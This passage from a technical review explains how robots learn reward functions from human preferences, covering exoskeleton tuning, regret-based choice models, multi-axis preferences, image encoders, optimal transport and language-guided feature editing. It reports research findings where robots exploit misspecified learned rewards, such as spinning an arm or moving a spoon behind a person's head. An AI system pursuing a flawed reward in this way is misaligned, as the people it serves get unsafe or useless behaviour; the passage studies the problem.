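where H is the entropy, in bits, of a set of probabilities: 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is low when the person, whatever their weights, would answer without hesitation. For paths A and B the terms are 0.99 and 0.29, which gives the 0.70 bits in the table. For two identical paths both terms are 1, so the gain is zero.

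Bıyık and colleagues compared the two goals, information gain and volume removal, in four simulated environments, including a car, a robot that throws objects into baskets and a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four. Simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain, depending on the environment, and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Adding an "about equal" option reduced errors for both and helped volume removal greatly, but information gain still learned faster.

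Fifteen people then answered questions about the car and the throwing robot, and twelve about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in mixed order. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three environments. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

These findings seem to conflict with the more recent study by Dennler, Shi and colleagues, whose participants disliked being asked to rank the most informative behaviours. The stage of learning may explain part of the difference. Early on, the person can easily answer many questions whose answers the robot can't predict, but later the only informative questions left are between behaviours the person likes about equally.

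The robot may do better to stop asking questions at that point. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, such as one for the time a person needs to answer, from each question's information gain. They prove that the robot should stop when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining question.

### Comparing steps in an exoskeleton

An exoskeleton is a robot that a person wears, usually to help them walk. The wearer can try two settings and say which felt better. Comparisons help because the wearer can't demonstrate the right motion, which depends on the machine, and a camera can't record whether a step feels comfortable.

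In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used such comparisons to adjust the walking motion of Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton. Engineers often tune these machines to minimise a measured quantity, such as the energy used per distance walked. Tucker and colleagues instead asked the wearer to compare trials and suggest improvements. They argue that walking in an exoskeleton is so unfamiliar that people can compare two trials more easily and reliably than they can score one. Unlike a comparison, a suggestion can point to a setting that the wearer hasn't tried yet. Their algorithm, CoSpar, consistently found settings that the wearers preferred.

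Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations, and a person can try only a few dozen. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended CoSpar to LineCoSpar, which searches along one line through the space of combinations at a time. It needed few trials both in simulation and with people. Wearers' preferences tended to follow objective measures of how dynamic the walking was, but the learned preferences also differed between people.

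Both algorithms learn from the wearer alone. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, used data from earlier wearers as well as the current one to tune four settings of an ankle exoskeleton. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, an evolutionary algorithm generates variations on settings that people in a previous study liked. A neural network trained on that study's data ranks the variations, and the wearer compares the top-ranked one with their previous choice. Each answer leads to a new round of variations. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses only each wearer's own preferences, because gathering preferences from many people beforehand is expensive.

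A reward function for an exoskeleton avoids much of the problem of mismatched features because its inputs are the exoskeleton's settings. The robot doesn't need features for comfort, fatigue or stability, since the wearer weighs those and reports only an overall preference. But the robot doesn't learn why the wearer prefers certain settings, so a preference for a certain step length on a flat floor may not carry over to a slope.

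### Does a choice reveal reward or regret?

All the driving comparisons concern a trajectory's total reward, calculated from hand-written features. Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted features with a neural network trained on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. In much of the later work on robots and language models, researchers follow this approach and assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward.

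Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't always prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

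They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When the outcome of every action is certain,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward that the robot can still earn from a given state. The noisily rational model then applies to regret instead of reward:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret of clip 1 − regret of clip 2))

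Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it delivers the coffee, and it stands five steps from the desk. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the desk, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the desk | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

People should choose each clip half of the time if they go by the sum, but choose the first 98% of the time if they go by regret. The two models agree when outcomes are certain and the clips show whole runs that begin in the same state and finish the task. They therefore predict the same choice between the full coffee paths A and B, and differ mainly on excerpts.

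Knox and colleagues also proved that, given unlimited data, choices based on regret contain enough information to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while choices based on summed reward sometimes don't. If the coffee robot's reward for each step changes from −1 to +1, both two-step clips gain four points, so people's choices stay the same. But a robot that earns a point for every step will never deliver the coffee. This problem arises in any task that can end early, and the summed-reward model failed badly in such tasks until Knox and colleagues added a fix. Some researchers avoid the problem by making every run equally long.

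A second gap concerns luck. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize or losing ten points, while the safe option gives zero. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher sum will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Choices based on regret would differ between the two prizes, because they depend on the quality of the decision rather than its outcome.

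To find out how real people choose, Knox and colleagues showed clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid to people recruited online. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. Participants learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

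| Model of the person | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the error into a probability. Regret described people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The difference between the models was clearer among pairs of clips with the same gap in summed reward, where people still favoured the clip that left the van in a better position.

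With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, it did worse than moving at random. So the choice of model matters when people can give only a few answers, as when an owner teaches a robot at home.

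The regret model has practical drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. It also requires V, so the learning algorithm must recompute the best possible behaviour whenever its estimate of the reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated V from a set of policies prepared in advance, which is manageable on a small grid but much harder for a robot arm that relies on camera images.

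*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna et al., 2023) avoids this calculation by training a policy on people's choices without first learning a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm models their choices as based on summed reward. Regret is the sum, over all steps, of how far each action fell short of the best one available. The algorithm therefore learns the negative of each shortfall as if it were a reward.

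This may do little harm in the scene where people gave their answers, since the best action scores zero and every other action scores less. But in a new scene the best actions may be completely different, and the robot then loses the main advantage of learning a reward.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach by trying to make people's answers fit the model. Knox and colleagues had already suspected that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the wording of the question could influence which they judge. The follow-up also acknowledges that many researchers keep the older model because it makes a reward simpler to learn and much existing work builds on it. Coaching might suit paid annotators, but a robot's owner would have to adapt to the algorithm, and an answer that fits the model better isn't necessarily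 closer to what the owner wants.

### Asking for the reasons

A single choice combines everything the person noticed. Someone who prefers one path for a robot arm may be worried about a nearby laptop, or may just like to see the arm move along the edge of the desk. Basu, Singhal and Dragan addressed this in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) by adding questions about features to comparisons of simulated drives. The answers gave the robot more information per question and led to driving that better matched people's preferences. But people could only refer to the seven features the researchers had defined.

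Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the features themselves. An annotator watches two videos of a robot, types how they differ, such as in speed or carefulness, and picks the better video for each difference. Torne and colleagues call each of these an axis. In the coffee example, the annotator could mark path A as better for speed and path B as better for the laptop's safety, whereas a single overall answer would record only that B was better.

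One neural network learns to score videos on every axis. It starts from Qwen 3.5 VL, a vision-language model, and receives the video along with the text of the axis. Because the text is part of the input, the network can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar without anybody merging the labels. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ the loss is

loss = −Σₖ log σ( (2yₖ − 1) · (r(τ₁, lₖ) − r(τ₂, lₖ)) )

Here lₖ is the text of axis k, and r is the score on that axis. The label yₖ is 1 if the annotator preferred τ₁ on that axis and 0 if they preferred τ₂, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each axis separately. If the annotator considers the videos equal on an axis, the method drops that label. The network scores each moment using everything up to that point, and r is the sum of these scores. Annotators always compare whole runs, so they never have to judge two excerpts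 from different stages of a task.

The robot could now add up the scores and look for the behaviour with the highest total. Instead, Torne and colleagues train a policy to imitate every recorded run, good or bad, while telling it how that run scored:

policy loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, l₁, r(τ, l₁), …, l_K, r(τ, l_K))

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action aₜ in state sₜ. The scores form part of the text instruction. For example, an instruction to put toast on a plate may come with a speed of 0.5 and a hygiene of −2.1, where 0 is the average of the recorded runs and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The policy learns what slow, careless or unhygienic runs look like as well as good ones. When the robot goes to work, somebody asks for high scores. The method can then repeat the cycle by recording new runs, collecting more preferences and training again.

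### Setting a table and plating toast

The four real tasks used a Franka arm with two cameras. The robot had to lay a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup; move toast from a tray to a plate, preferably with a spatula; fold a pair of shorts three times; and put a cube into whichever of three bowls somebody asked for. The main comparison was with a version that used only judgements of which video was better overall, but trained its policy in the same way. One variant received the same number of video pairs, and another received about as many answers in total, except for the shorts, where matching the number of answers would have cost too much. Behaviour cloning imitated the original demonstrations, and filtered cloning also imitated the robot's own successful runs.

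| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered cloning | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The average gain over the next best method, filtered cloning, was 38 percentage points. This figure is given in the abstract as the average for all six tasks, but it covers only the four real ones. Each method had only 20 runs per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. For example, the success rates of 55% and 30% on the shorts task represent 11 and 6 successes.

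The toast task shows most clearly why overall preferences can fail. One run might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might deliver it safely with the bare gripper, which is unhygienic. Annotators had no consistent way to choose between them. On the table task, the methods that learned only from success and failure put things in the right places but often dropped the plates.

The cube task is a less fair comparison. Each bowl was one of the axes, so the new method could be asked for a particular bowl. A single score for overall quality can't express which of three bowls somebody wants this time, and the other methods' success rates were close to the one in three expected by chance. Without this task, the average gain over filtered cloning is 33 points, which is still large.

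Torne and colleagues fixed the axes in advance for the table, shorts and cube tasks, so the axes were less free than the method's name suggests. Only the toast annotators wrote their own. They compared 295 pairs of videos and used 41 different labels, which fell into six topics such as speed, hygiene and plating quality. In further rounds of folding shorts with freely written labels, people first commented on whether each fold happened. Once the robot folded reliably, they commented on wrinkles and alignment instead. With a fixed list of features, somebody would have had to notice this change and update the list.

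Each label took people about half as long as an overall preference, because they watched the two videos once and gave several answers. With around five labels per pair, labeling a pair still took longer than giving one overall preference.

### Steering and combining behaviours

The two simulated tasks separate the possible reasons for the gain. In the first, the robot had to put a loaf of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 84% of runs and the better of the versions that used overall preferences in 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. Another method averaged the same scores for each axis into one number, which it used to decide how strongly to imitate each run. It succeeded in only 18%. So in this task, giving the policy each run's score mattered far more than splitting the score into axes.

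The second task required the robot to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast and slow runs to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. A policy with both speed and the right peg as goals succeeded every time and took about 35% less time than the better policy trained on overall preferences. It combined the speed of the fast left-peg runs with the destination of the right-peg runs. The policies trained on overall preferences stayed about as slow as the demonstrations.

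Torne and colleagues then directed the same policy to the left peg without retraining it, and it again succeeded every time. They describe such steering as impossible for the other methods, but the policies trained on overall preferences also reached the left peg in 96% to 97% of runs, though more slowly. The bowl task provides stronger evidence, because the robot had three destinations to choose from and the other methods mostly failed. Neither simulated task tested the use of language, since their networks had a separate output for each axis and received no text.

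The axes resemble the features that people taught with traced motions in FERL, but a person can add one by typing its name and comparing a few hundred videos instead of guiding the arm. Their labels also make sense to people, unlike the numbers in an embedding learned from similarity questions. However, the comparisons on each axis don't show how much that axis matters to the person. Someone may judge path A faster and path B safer without revealing which they would choose. The scores requested at the start of a run set that trade-off, and somebody has to pick them by hand because Torne and colleagues leave choosing them automatically to future work. A request for both extreme speed and extreme care may also describe a run unlike any the policy has learned from.

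## Camera images: which details a learned reward depends on

The rewards for taxi routes, pushes and simulated drives used a short list of hand-chosen features, but a robot that learns from camera images has no such list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and a neural network can base its reward on any pattern in them that separates good examples from bad ones. Suppose a person prefers the videos in which a robot carries coffee around a laptop. In those videos the cup stays away from the laptop, but the arm also bends to the left and casts its shadow on the far side of the desk. A reward that depends on the shadow fits the person's choices as well as one that depends on the cup's distance from the laptop.

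### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. Their networks received at most a few dozen labelled numbers instead of images, which should have made the problem easier. They generated every preference from a known true reward. They used three tasks, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target (Reacher), a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

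Mixing random actions into a good policy produced both good and bad trajectories. A reward network was trained on 52,326 comparisons between these trajectories and tested on 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories of the same kind. Reinforcement learning then produced one policy from the learned reward and another from the true reward.

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
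|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward for Reacher gave the failing policy trained on it 45.0 points and the successful policy only 3.4, so the failure came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning.

In the feeding task, for example, the true reward penalises the distance between spoon and mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training trajectories, so the network could use the signed difference in position instead. At 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, both versions give −20. At 20 centimetres behind it, the true reward is still −20, but the signed version gives +20, more than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. The test comparisons also contained few positions behind the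 mouth, so they couldn't reveal the error. It appeared during reinforcement learning, which searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, even if that is unlike any in the training data.

In Reacher, fast rotation was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data. The learned reward gave a small bonus for speed, so the robot folded its arm and spun. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors reward confusion and compares them with a known failure in the game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

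Irrelevant inputs made the confusion worse. In Reacher, performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues added more of them. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward needs.

Small amounts of noise in the preferences also made the resulting policies far worse, even though the network's test accuracy stayed as high as before. The simulated person in this test followed the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 and mislabelled only about 3% of the pairs. Larger networks didn't reliably help. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely on the states the robot later visited.

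Hiding relevant information was even worse. In one version of the feeding task, the learned reward led to 97% success when the network could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. With the true reward, a policy succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either. The robot therefore needed to observe the food to learn what the person wanted, but not to do the task.

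More comparisons raised feeding success from 6% to 60% but hardly changed results on the other two tasks. Penalising the robot for straying from the training data made results worse. Itch scratching improved with one added input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The network's existing inputs contained enough information to compute this, but it never learned to do so. This supports the approach in FERL, where a person teaches a feature separately before the robot learns its weight.

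### Preferences for the encoder only

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar division of labour to images. Its method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses a person's choices only to learn which visual details matter. RAPL starts with an encoder (a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers) already trained on a large collection of photographs. It then uses the person's choices to adjust only the encoder's last layer, which produces 32 numbers for each frame.

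The person ranks three videos. RAPL then adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video lies closer to the best one than the worst does. If d is the distance between two videos, the training maximises

P = exp(−d(best, second)) / [exp(−d(best, second)) + exp(−d(best, worst))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to distances. The triplets resemble those in SIRL, but in SIRL a person judges which videos are similar, while RAPL infers similarity from how much the person likes each video. An encoder tuned this way is therefore specific to that person's preference.

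RAPL scores a new video of the robot by how closely its frames match those of a video the person likes. It measures the match using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

### Three frames against three

Suppose each video has three frames, and each frame carries one third of the video's total mass. A transport plan μ states how much of each new frame's mass goes to each frame of the preferred video. It has to use up every new frame and fill every preferred one. Moving mass between two frames costs c, the distance between their embeddings, and the optimal plan μ* has the lowest total cost. The reward for frame t of the new video is

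r(t) = −Σ c(t, t′) · μ*(t, t′)

where the sum runs over the frames t′ of the preferred video.

In the coffee example, suppose the encoder produces two numbers: how far the cup has travelled across the desk, and its closeness to the laptop. In the preferred video, the cup goes around the laptop, and the frames are encoded as (0, 0.1), (0.5, 0.1) and (1, 0.1). In the new video, the cup goes over the laptop, and the frames are encoded as (0, 0.1), (0.5, 0.8) and (1, 0.1). The cost here is the sum of the differences in the two numbers.

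| New video | To preferred start | To preferred middle | To preferred end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Middle, over the laptop | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| End | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The plan with the lowest total cost matches start with start, middle with middle and end with end. Its total cost is 0.7 / 3 = 0.23, while the next best matching has a total cost of 0.57. The middle frame gets a reward of −0.23 and the other two get 0, so the robot learns that it went wrong in the middle.

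If the encoder measured only progress across the desk, it would register no difference in any of the three matches, and the route over the laptop would get a perfect score. Optimal transport can penalise only the differences that the encoder represents, so RAPL tunes the encoder first.

Finding the exact transport plan for long videos takes too much computation, so RAPL uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which quickly finds a slightly more spread-out plan. Because there may be several good ways to do a task, RAPL keeps ten expert videos and compares the robot's video with the closest one.

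### Tests with simulated people

All the preferences in the 2023 experiments came from a simulated person with a known reward. The policies received the true positions of the objects, and only the rewards used images. This made the comparison between rewards cleaner, but it also made the task easier than one in which the robot must act from images too.

The first tests used X-MAGICAL, a simple flat world in which a robot pushes objects to a goal. In one task the person wanted the robot to stay out of a forbidden zone, and in the other to push two objects together instead of one at a time. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL reached about 80% success on the first task and 60% on the second, similar to policies trained on the true reward. Another encoder, trained to measure progress from 500 demonstrations, gave high rewards to robots that approached the goal through the forbidden zone.

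Tian and colleagues then simulated a Franka arm pushing two objects together on a table. A harder version added cubes and distracting colours, and the person cared only about the rectangular blocks. RAPL succeeded in about 70% of runs on the original version and about 65% on the harder one. None of the alternatives got much above 10%, including a network that learned the reward directly from the same 150 triplets. The table shows how closely each learned reward's ranking of the moments in a video matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

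| Reward | Franka, two objects | Franka, with clutter | Kuka, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Learned directly from preferences | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Optimal transport, encoder tuned on task images without preferences | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Optimal transport, untuned R3M encoder | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The last two rows show that optimal transport contributes little without a suitable encoder. Maps of the image regions that most influenced each network show that the direct method relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal. This may explain why the direct method failed. Doubling its data to 300 triplets improved it only slightly, whereas RAPL still succeeded 45% of the time with 25 triplets. However, RAPL has one extra source of information: it compares each video with an expert's, but the direct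 method scores each image without a reference.

### Another robot's body

The Kuka column in the table shows how well the rewards transferred to a different robot arm. Tian and colleagues trained the rewards on videos of the Franka arm, then used them without further training to teach a Kuka arm. RAPL's success rate was again close to that of the true reward, while the other methods rarely succeeded. A reward that depends on the Franka arm's appearance provides little useful guidance for an arm that looks different.

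In X-MAGICAL, a longer stick learned from a reward trained on videos of a short stick, which struggles to keep two objects together. Success rose from about 60% to 80%. The reward had evidently captured the goal of keeping the objects together, and the longer stick was better at it. These are modest changes of body, though, and the experiments did not include learning from videos of human hands.

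Optimal transport doesn't guarantee such transfer. *AtomEgo* (2026) used it during training to make a robot policy's internal representations of human and robot movements more similar. This did not improve control, and it did more harm in unfamiliar conditions than any other variant tested. However, *AtomEgo* trained policies, not rewards, and did not use preferences to decide which similarities mattered.

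### Cups, forks and bags of crisps

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used preferences from real people. It started with policies that controlled a real Franka arm from camera images and had learned from 100 varied demonstrations per task. These policies could often do the task, but in ways the user disliked, such as putting the gripper inside a cup instead of holding the handle, touching the tines of a fork, or squeezing a bag of crisps in the middle.

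Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day, so the researchers asked for only 20 and used them to tune RAPL's encoder. They then used RAPL's reward to rank other videos, producing 200 artificial rankings. With these, they adjusted the policy by direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of preferred actions without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. The user judged the adjusted policy in 15 arrangements of each task, and the table gives the share of acceptable behaviour.

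| Task | Original policy | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Crisps | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On average, RAPL did as well as the version with 100 rankings made by hand, with a fifth of the human effort. A difference of 0.1 amounts to only one or two runs, so RAPL's small lead over the 60-ranking version on the cup and fork means little. Its advantage over the direct reward with the same 20 rankings is much clearer.

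### Spreading ten labels over thousands of videos

Tuning an encoder for every person and task is inconvenient. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps optimal transport but leaves the encoder unchanged. Its method, VOTP, uses a network already trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities. The network embeds a whole clip at once, so it can represent movement as well as appearance.

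VOTP also uses the transport plan differently, to match unlabelled clips with the few clips a person has compared. If one unlabelled clip mostly matches the clips the person chose and another mostly matches those they rejected, VOTP labels the first as preferred. It discards doubtful cases and trains an ordinary reward network on the rest.

With ten labelled pairs per task, VOTP averaged 67.6% success on four simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 31.0% for a reward trained on the ten pairs alone, 64.0% for the best rival method and 71.0% for the true reward. A script supplied the labels for these tasks. Luu and colleagues also changed the lighting, textures and background of the unlabelled videos in two tasks, which made little difference.

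VOTP also learned rewards from human labels for a real Sawyer arm. With five comparisons, the arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, and with ten, it opened a drawer in 7 of 10. Rewards trained on the same comparisons without VOTP's extra labels led to 5 successes in each task. On one failed attempt to lift the banana, the reward trained without the extra labels was high, while VOTP's stayed low.

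This seems to contradict the earlier finding that untuned encoders fail, but the difference in tasks may explain it. A general video network can probably recognise that a banana has been lifted or a drawer opened, whereas the simulated people in the RAPL experiments cared about how the robot reached the outcome. VOTP's experiments did not include RAPL, so they don't show which method would do better on such preferences.

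### The order of the frames

Matching frames also does not force the robot to do things in the right order, a weakness that Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*. If the robot in the three-frame example carried the coffee around the laptop in reverse, from the desk's far side to the start, its video would contain the same three frames as the preferred video, so the transport cost would be zero and the score perfect.

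Their alternative, ORCA, estimates the probability that the robot has covered the expert's frames in order:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ · distance between robot frame t and expert frame j)

Let C(t, j) be the coverage of the first j expert frames by time t. It is the larger of two values:

- C(t−1, j), which keeps the coverage the robot already had
- C(t, j−1) · P(t, j), which extends the coverage by matching frame j after the earlier ones

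The reward at time t is the coverage of all expert frames except the last, multiplied by how well the robot's current frame matches the last one. Suppose λ is set so that a cup half a desk away counts as a match with probability 0.1. The correct trip then ends with a reward of 1, while the backwards trip never gets above 0.01.

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA with demonstrations whose timing differed from the robot's. On Meta-world's simulated arm tasks, ORCA achieved an average normalised return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best method that matches individual frames.

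*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses ordered coverage to produce preferences without asking people. Its method, PGPG, compares segments of the robot's own attempts by how much progress each makes along an expert demonstration. It measures progress by subtracting the coverage score at the start of a segment from the score at the end. An arm that hovers at 0.9 for ten steps therefore gets 0, while an arm that advances from 0 to 0.8 in the same time gets 0.8. Adding up the scores at every step would rank the hovering arm higher, because it would collect 9 points, more than the advancing arm.

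They fine-tuned simulated policies that started with success rates of about 40% and compared ordered coverage with a version of optimal transport adapted to sequences.

| Task | Optimal transport, scores added up | Optimal transport, progress only | Ordered coverage, scores added up | Ordered coverage, progress only (PGPG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 20.7% | 82.0% | 32.0% | 96.7% |
| Move a can | 58.7% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 89.3% |
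| Put a nut on a rod | 62.7% | 51.3% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 36.7% | 43.3% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 32.0% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 56.0% |

PGPG also raised the average success rate of GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained model that controls robots using images and instructions, from 50.5% to 72.1% on ten simulated tasks. PGPG used five demonstrations and 20 of the robot's own attempts per task. Imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts reached 64.8%, but required the simulator to report which attempts had succeeded. Neither method could teach the robot to put two moka pots on a stove, a task in which all 20 attempts had failed.

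For tasks with several steps, the evidence for ordered coverage is now stronger than the evidence for plain frame matching. But ordered coverage assumes fairly steady progress, so a robot that has to undo a step before continuing may get a poor score. It also depends on the encoder. On the nut task, PGPG succeeded 72.0% of the time with R3M, which did badly without tuning in the RAPL experiments, and 42.7% with another general-purpose encoder. Luu and colleagues do not tune the encoder to a person's preferences, so their method can learn to keep coffee away from a laptop only if the demonstrations show this and the encoder happens to represent it. Combining ordered coverage with an encoder tuned by RAPL might address both weaknesses, but neither of the 2026 methods tries this.

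## Corrections in words: the FLEX feature editor

RAPL needed 20 or more rankings to learn which details of an image a person cared about. The person could also have told the robot this in one sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, from MIT and New York University, builds on this idea with FLEX (the Flexible Feature Editing Pipeline), which uses a language model to turn a typed correction into changes to the robot's list of features.

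FLEX takes features from words and weights from demonstrations because the two carry different information. A detour alone doesn't show whether the person cares about the laptop or the bowl next to it. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" identifies the laptop as the object that matters and suggests that the concern is damage. It doesn't specify how long a detour the robot should take to avoid the laptop, but demonstrations give some evidence about that.

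The robot starts by following the best path under its current features and weights. The person compares this path with the one they had in mind and types a correction. FLEX then looks for the set of features Φ that best explains the correction:

P(Φ | correction, current features) ∝ P(correction | Φ, current features)

This treats every set of features as equally likely beforehand. Nobody can calculate such probabilities for free-form sentences, so FLEX uses GPT-4o to propose a suitable set directly. The robot then uses the maximum entropy method to relearn its weights from demonstrations and plans a new path.

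### From the laptop to all electronics

Suppose the robot's features are path length and closeness to a wooden bowl, and the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes three edits in a fixed order.

ADD checks whether the existing features cover the correction. They don't, so the language model names a new feature, closeness to the laptop, and writes a short Python function to compute it.

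GENERALIZE has the model state the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences, then broaden any feature that serves this purpose. It relies on a list of properties for each object. In the coffee scene, the laptop is rectangular, metal and electronic, and a phone is lightweight, metal and electronic. Because both are also metal, the model has to identify "electronic" as the property that explains the worry about spills. The new function averages over every electronic object in the scene, so it will cover a phone added later, provided somebody has labelled it as electronic.

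MASK goes through the features one at a time and removes those the robot doesn't need for its reward. The researchers found that asking about each feature separately gave more consistent answers than asking about the whole list at once.

| Step | Features afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | Path length, closeness to the bowl |
| ADD | Path length, closeness to the bowl, closeness to the laptop |
| GENERALIZE | Path length, closeness to the bowl, closeness to electronics |
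| MASK | Path length, closeness to electronics |

Once the bowl is removed, the robot can no longer learn from the demonstrations to give it any weight, even if it stood next to the laptop in every one of them.

The order matters because each edit works on the result of the one before. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, there would be no laptop feature to broaden, and the phone would stay unprotected until the next correction. Suppose instead that the robot already measures closeness to the laptop and the person types "Don't spill on my phone too". If MASK ran before GENERALIZE, it could delete the laptop feature as irrelevant to the phone before GENERALIZE could broaden it to cover electronics. Other orders would have to repeat some edits to reach a consistent set of features.

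### Seven scenarios on a grid

In the first experiment, a simulated robot crossed a 9-by-9 grid. In the kitchen version, it had to avoid a stove and a kettle but could ignore a fridge. In the other version, it had to avoid lava and a swamp but could ignore a meadow. Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three edits. Each method received a faulty set of features and a correction, such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove", then learned weights from simulated expert demonstrations.

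FLEX had three rivals, all using GPT-4o. ALGAE, from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, can only add features. MFE starts with an exhaustive list and removes whatever seems irrelevant. USF has the language model write the whole new list in one step. The score is

normalized reward = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

where R is the true reward of the robot's path, so 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst.

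| Edits needed | ALGAE | MFE | USF | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
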